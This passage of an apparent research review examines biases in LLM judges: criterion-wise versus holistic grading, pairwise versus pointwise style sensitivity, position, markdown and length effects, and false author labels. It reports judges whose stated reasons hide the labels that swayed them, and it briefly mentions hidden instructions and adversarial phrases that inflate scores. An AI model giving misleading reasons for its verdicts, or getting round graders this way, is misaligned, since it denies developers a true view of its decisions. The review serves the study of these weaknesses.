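| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Before training, two of the four models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they graded the whole rubric at once than when they graded each criterion in isolation. Qwen3-8B shows the risk of using isolated verdicts as the standard. Its isolated and whole-rubric verdicts agreed 81.9% of the time before training and 87.4% afterwards, but its whole-rubric verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by 4.2 points. If GPT-4.1 is a good guide, training made the model more consistent by moving its whole-rubric verdicts towards its less accurate isolated ones.

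For Llama-3.1-8B, consistency and agreement with GPT-4.1 both improved. The differences for the two larger Qwen models are small enough to be due to chance. Since GPT-4.1 may make the same errors as the models it was used to check, a proper test would need human verdicts on the criteria where the two modes give different verdicts.

### Criterion-by-criterion marking within one request

A judge can also go through the criteria one by one in a single request and then give one overall mark. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, compared this with giving a mark directly and with choosing a degree class first and then a mark within it. They used psychology assignments from three British universities and three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They combined the three strategies with different rubrics and different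 information about typical marks to make 27 prompts, and tried every prompt on 146 assignments.

No strategy was best for every model. Gemini's marks were closer to the human ones when it went through the criteria, while Claude did better when it chose the degree class first. GPT's accuracy hardly depended on the strategy. Unexpectedly, giving the models the university's full rubric instead of none increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to the other two.

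This experiment is weak evidence about grading criteria in isolation, because the model had all the criteria and the whole assignment in the same request. Its impression from one criterion could still affect how it judged the next, and it returned only one mark, so there were no sub-scores to check for a halo effect. The experiment does show that telling a model to work through the criteria doesn't reliably make its marks more accurate.

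Corsi and colleagues also measured how closely the marks followed the language of the assignments, including vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. They used 608 other assignments and the prompt that had worked best for each model. Language and university together explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variance in the human marks. The models tended to give higher marks to assignments with more complex sentences, while sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

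Human marks contain more random error, which lowers the share of variance that any factor can explain, but this probably accounts for only part of the gap. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers was as low as 0.47 on some compulsory units. If 47% of the variance in these human marks were reliable, language and university would explain about 24% of that reliable part, still less than for any of the models.

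Each model used only one prompt at this stage, so the analysis can't show whether marking criterion by criterion made the models rely less on language. But sentence complexity still predicted the marks given by GPT and Gemini, which both marked this way, as it did for Claude, which chose the degree class first.

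## Answers judged alone or side by side when style is manipulated

Corsi and colleagues' models gave higher marks to assignments with more complex sentences, but students who write complex sentences may also know more psychology. Changing an answer's style but not its substance avoids this problem. Researchers have mostly done this with pointwise grading, where the judge scores one response by itself, and pairwise grading, where it chooses between two responses shown side by side. Research on how people price things suggests that pointwise grading should be more vulnerable to surface cues.

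### Two second-hand dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Some students saw and priced two dictionaries, while others saw and priced only one. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices.

| Dictionary | Price when seen alone | Price when seen with the other |
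|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee explains the reversal with the evaluability hypothesis. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore had to rely mostly on the cover. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, so the number of entries influenced their prices more.

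The difference between the two prices for dictionaries seen alone is weak evidence (p = .1), though the reversal as a whole was highly significant. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Students said what salary they would offer two programmers, one with high grades and little experience and one with lower grades and much more experience. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report that students who saw only one programmer offered $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the one with high grades and $33,200 to the experienced one.

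People can value a worse option more highly when they judge each option alone. In Hsee (1998), people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time.

If fluency, like the cover, is easy to judge alone, and the quality of an argument, like the number of entries, is hard to judge without a comparison, then graders who see one answer should be swayed more by fluency than graders who see two. The earlier cue-weight calculation gives the same result, because in it the evidence of substance is less precise when an answer is graded alone.

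Knowing an attribute's range can also make it easier to judge, even without a rival to compare. Hsee had students price two CD players, one with less distortion (a measure of sound quality that few of them understood) and one that held more CDs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the better-sounding one and $256 for the larger one. The order reversed, to $222 and $177, among students who also saw only one player but were told that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market.

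An examiner who has marked hundreds of answers to the same question has a similar idea of the range, even though they arrive one at a time. Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge options in sequence may compare them with earlier ones they recall. The hypothesis therefore applies better to someone, such as a crowd worker, who rates a single text of an unfamiliar kind than to a trained examiner.

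Side-by-side judgement is not always better, either. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether judging options separately or together is reliable. Someone who will only look up common terms may not need a dictionary with 20,000 entries, but the difference in size is hard to ignore when two dictionaries are compared.

### Language models and distracting styles

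The best-known test of the two formats on language models had the opposite result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that six language models had given to questions on subjects such as maths and writing, and recorded which of two answers an LLM judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more distracting style, with instructions to keep its factual claims, right or wrong. A flip occurred when the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The table gives averages for four open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

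| Style added to the losing answer | Preference flipped, pairwise | Preference flipped, answers scored separately from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger models weren't clearly more resistant. Llama 3.3 70B flipped 42.5% of its pairwise choices when the losing answer became assertive, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B flipped 33.3%.

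The gap between 35% and 9% probably exaggerates the difference in how much style influences the judge. Suppose the losing answer scores 5 and the winner 6. If the new style adds one point, the two answers tie and there is no flip, so the style has to add two points to reverse the preference. In pairwise grading, a slight change of opinion may be enough. (This assumes that Tripathi and colleagues counted flips with whole-number scores. They calculated scores from the probabilities the judge gave to each number, but such averages would rarely tie unless someone rounded them, and ties were common.)

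The ties come from a second experiment, in which answers had to follow formatting rules such as using exactly three paragraphs. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, judges scoring them separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges comparing them side by side could also declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. A tie is the right verdict here, but a high tie rate alone doesn't show good judgment, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would also tie every time.

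Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges could tell an answer that followed all three of its formatting rules from one that broke some of them but was written more assertively. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed. This is better evidence for separate scoring than the flip rates, because one answer really was worse than the other. The test covered only two judges and one style.

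The first experiment also lacks a control in which some of the losing answers are rewritten without changing their tone. If a judge's original choice was nearly random, any rewrite might reverse it, so this control would show how many of the flips came from the distracting style.

### Why the models' result may differ from Hsee's

Hsee's dictionaries differed in number of entries as well as appearance, so comparing them could show buyers which had more entries. If both had contained 20,000 entries, seeing them together would hardly have made a buyer care less about the torn cover. Similarly, comparing two answers that differ only in style can reveal only that difference.

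The answers that broke formatting rules differed in substance, but a judge can count the paragraphs in an answer without seeing another one. Distortion in the CD players was similarly easy to judge alone once students knew its range. The evaluability hypothesis doesn't predict a reversal when both attributes are easy to judge alone, so the experiment is a weak test of it. A better test would use answers whose quality is hard to judge without a comparison, such as two explanations that differ in depth.

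A second answer may also help a language model less than it helps a person. Training on an enormous amount of text may have given the model a fairly stable standard for what an ordinary answer looks like. The second answer would then do little to refine that standard, but it would put a confident tone right next to a cautious one. Tripathi and colleagues suggest that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone, an idea that goes back at least to *The Comparative Trap* (2024). This explanation is plausible, but the flip rates would look much the same if the form of the answer were responsible.

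Hsee asked for a price in every condition and changed only what people saw, whereas Tripathi and colleagues changed both what the judge saw and whether it gave a score or a choice. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* finds that context affects people's prices less than their choices. Its explanation is that naming a price makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost. Scoring an answer from 1 to 7 might similarly lead a model to draw on outside standards. Researchers could separate the effect of what the judge sees from the effect of how it responds by showing it both answers and asking it to score each one.

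### More sensitive to style, or to everything

Pairwise grading could also be more sensitive to all differences between answers, including quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys' pairwise judgements recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. An LLM judge also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than when it used the rubric. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise found that pairwise judging separated AI systems more reliably than general-purpose rubric scores.

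Validity therefore depends on how large the effect of style is relative to the effect of substance. Suppose that in one format, polishing an answer adds 0.2 points and a factual error subtracts 0.4, while in another, polish adds 0.5 and the error subtracts 2. Style has a bigger effect in the second format, but it offsets only a quarter of an error there, compared with half in the first. Tripathi's experiment with broken rules comes close to measuring this ratio, and its results favour separate scoring for rules that are easy to check. The legal study's results favour comparison for quality that is harder to check, but the study didn't deliberately add a distracting style.

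Pairwise grading seems to resist universal adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring does, according to a study cited in *SoK*. These are short pieces of text that raise the score of almost any answer. They are found by searching for whatever raises a score, which makes them rather different from a confident tone, so the result doesn't contradict Tripathi and colleagues. But it does mean that separate scoring can't be called robust to surface cues in general.

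Pairwise grading also adds a cue of its own, since one answer has to come first. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first position was worth 8.6 percentage points on average, or 1.23 times the typical difference between systems that the evaluation was trying to detect. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out. (Separate scores can depend on order too, as Xu and colleagues found with the list of possible scores.)

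The position effect varies widely between judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the first answer was 0.2 percentage points from an even split, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away. Yet Qwen's verdicts were highly repeatable, with test-retest reliability above 0.95.

Position seems to matter most when the answers are otherwise similar. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare science news summaries of similar length and content. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the layout. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the original article in the prompt. Letting judges call two summaries equal and asking them to reflect before deciding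 reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

However, a tie option can hide real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) proposes checking for this with two kinds of pairs. In some, the answers differ only in decorations such as citation markers, so a tie is correct. In others, both answers reach the right conclusion but one has more complete reasoning, and a judge that declares a tie has missed that difference. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts whether answers are judged alone or side by side, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

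### Markdown and padding

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used pairs of answers that differed in formatting or length but that an unbiased judge should call equal. In one set, the answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the marked-up or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the marked-up or longer one.

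| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time. The length results are less certain because, with 50 pairs, chance alone could produce scores between about -0.28 and +0.28. Only Gemini Pro and Llama clearly preferred the longer answers. However, when the shorter answer had content cut from it, all five judges preferred the longer one at least 88% of the time.

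Markdown can make an answer easier to read, which might justify some preference for it. Soumik checked this by having two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

Studies that only observe length are harder to interpret. In Zarei and colleagues' first set of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. They then had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average gap between winner and loser was about one word. Some of the original advantage could have been deserved, since a longer summary has room for more facts. The revisions also changed the content as well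 as the length.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This does not rule out bias, because if better answers are usually longer, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, and a judge that penalized longer answers could show one near zero.

Length may also affect scores when judges grade answers separately. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about computer code, LLM judges were harsher than people overall, but less so on longer answers. The correlation between answer length and the gap between the two scores was 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. Either the models gave length too much credit or the people gave it too little. We can't compare this figure with the pairwise results, because the answers, the judges and the measure all differ.

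### False labels and missing reasons

A cue can be outside the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a line after each pair of answers falsely stating where they came from, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." They then swapped the labels while keeping the 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories the same.

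When the first factual answer was labeled "new" (2025) and the second "old" (1950), GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts depended on the label. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" shifted its choices by 18 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were reversed. Both judges had to give a reason for each choice, and they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned a label.

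Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the experiment with six judges and more labels. The table shows how many percentage points swapping the labels moved the choice between stories, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "new" | Reasons mentioning it | Shift towards "educated" | Reasons mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
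| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender had little effect, with shifts between 6 points towards "female" and 4 points towards "male".

When the answers were factual, two of the judges mentioned the education label more often, Qwen in 76% of its reasons and Gemma in 58%. But they also mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% and 25% of their reasons, although it barely changed their verdicts. A developer therefore can't rely on a judge's explanations to find out which cues affect it, and the same is true of the human judges who compared exam scripts.

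Paying attention to a label is sometimes reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about a detail that the judge can't check. It is harder to justify preferring a short story because its author is "educated".

Both experiments used only pairwise choices, so they don't show whether labels would matter less if the judge scored each answer alone. The evaluability hypothesis gives no reason to expect that they would, because "expert" sounds good without a comparison, just as a torn cover looks bad without one.

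### One overall score, separate criteria or excerpts

No published experiment seems to have planted the same style cue in a set of answers and compared its effect on an overall score, on criteria graded in separate calls, and on grades for excerpts. The existing effect sizes are for overall judgements, both pairwise and pointwise, so they don't show whether grading separate criteria or excerpts makes style matter more or less.

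*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to ask which response better satisfies particular criteria, because it says scoring components reduces the impact of confident but incorrect answers. One of Soumik's prompts does ask for scores on five criteria, but it asks for the overall verdict in the same request, and the judge can ignore those scores when it chooses a winner. Zarei and colleagues had judges go through the criteria one by one, but they tested changes within that method, and the cue was the order of the summaries, not their style.

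Asking about one criterion doesn't ensure that the criterion determines the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 medical conversations where a language model rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite while the replies stayed the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a reply that never discusses bleeding fails both "warns of bleeding" and "says there is no risk of bleeding". But if many of them came from a general impression of the reply, a confident style could affect them whatever the criterion was.

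The form of the criterion could also matter. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. A judge's slight preference for polished prose might raise a score out of 100 every time but change a yes-or-no verdict only in borderline cases. As with Tripathi's ties, fewer changed verdicts wouldn't necessarily mean the judge relied less on style.

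Wording can affect grades even when a judge marks a single short answer. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a judge marking science answers against a rubric was sensitive to synonym swaps but resisted instructions hidden in the answer. Hidden instructions worked much better on other rubric-based graders, succeeding in 56.9% of attacks on average in a study cited in *SoK*. Neither study graded the same answers again as part of something longer. The closest evidence on excerpts comes from Menini and colleagues, who found that workers judging tweets relied less on profanity when they saw the thread, but the researchers didn't add or remove the swear words.

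Agreement with people can't fill this gap. Soumik's most successful prompt, which combined criterion scores, step-by-step reasoning and both orders of the answers, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. As with Project Essay Grade, the increase could reflect better judgement or shared biases. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for validating judges mainly by their correlation with human ratings, without asking which aspects of those ratings the judges reproduce. They also point out that people and models often rate texts in different formats. The human raters for one popular set of summaries saw five at a time, while later studies compared their ratings with those of models that saw one or two.

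A direct experiment would need four versions of each answer, combining sound or flawed substance with plain or polished style. Judges would grade all four in each format, and researchers would compare how much the polish raised scores with how much the flaw lowered them. Excerpts would need extra care, because cutting up an answer can remove the cue or the flaw. If a confident opening sentence is in one excerpt and the mistake is in another, a judge could seem unswayed by the confidence when grading the second excerpt only because that excerpt doesn't contain it.
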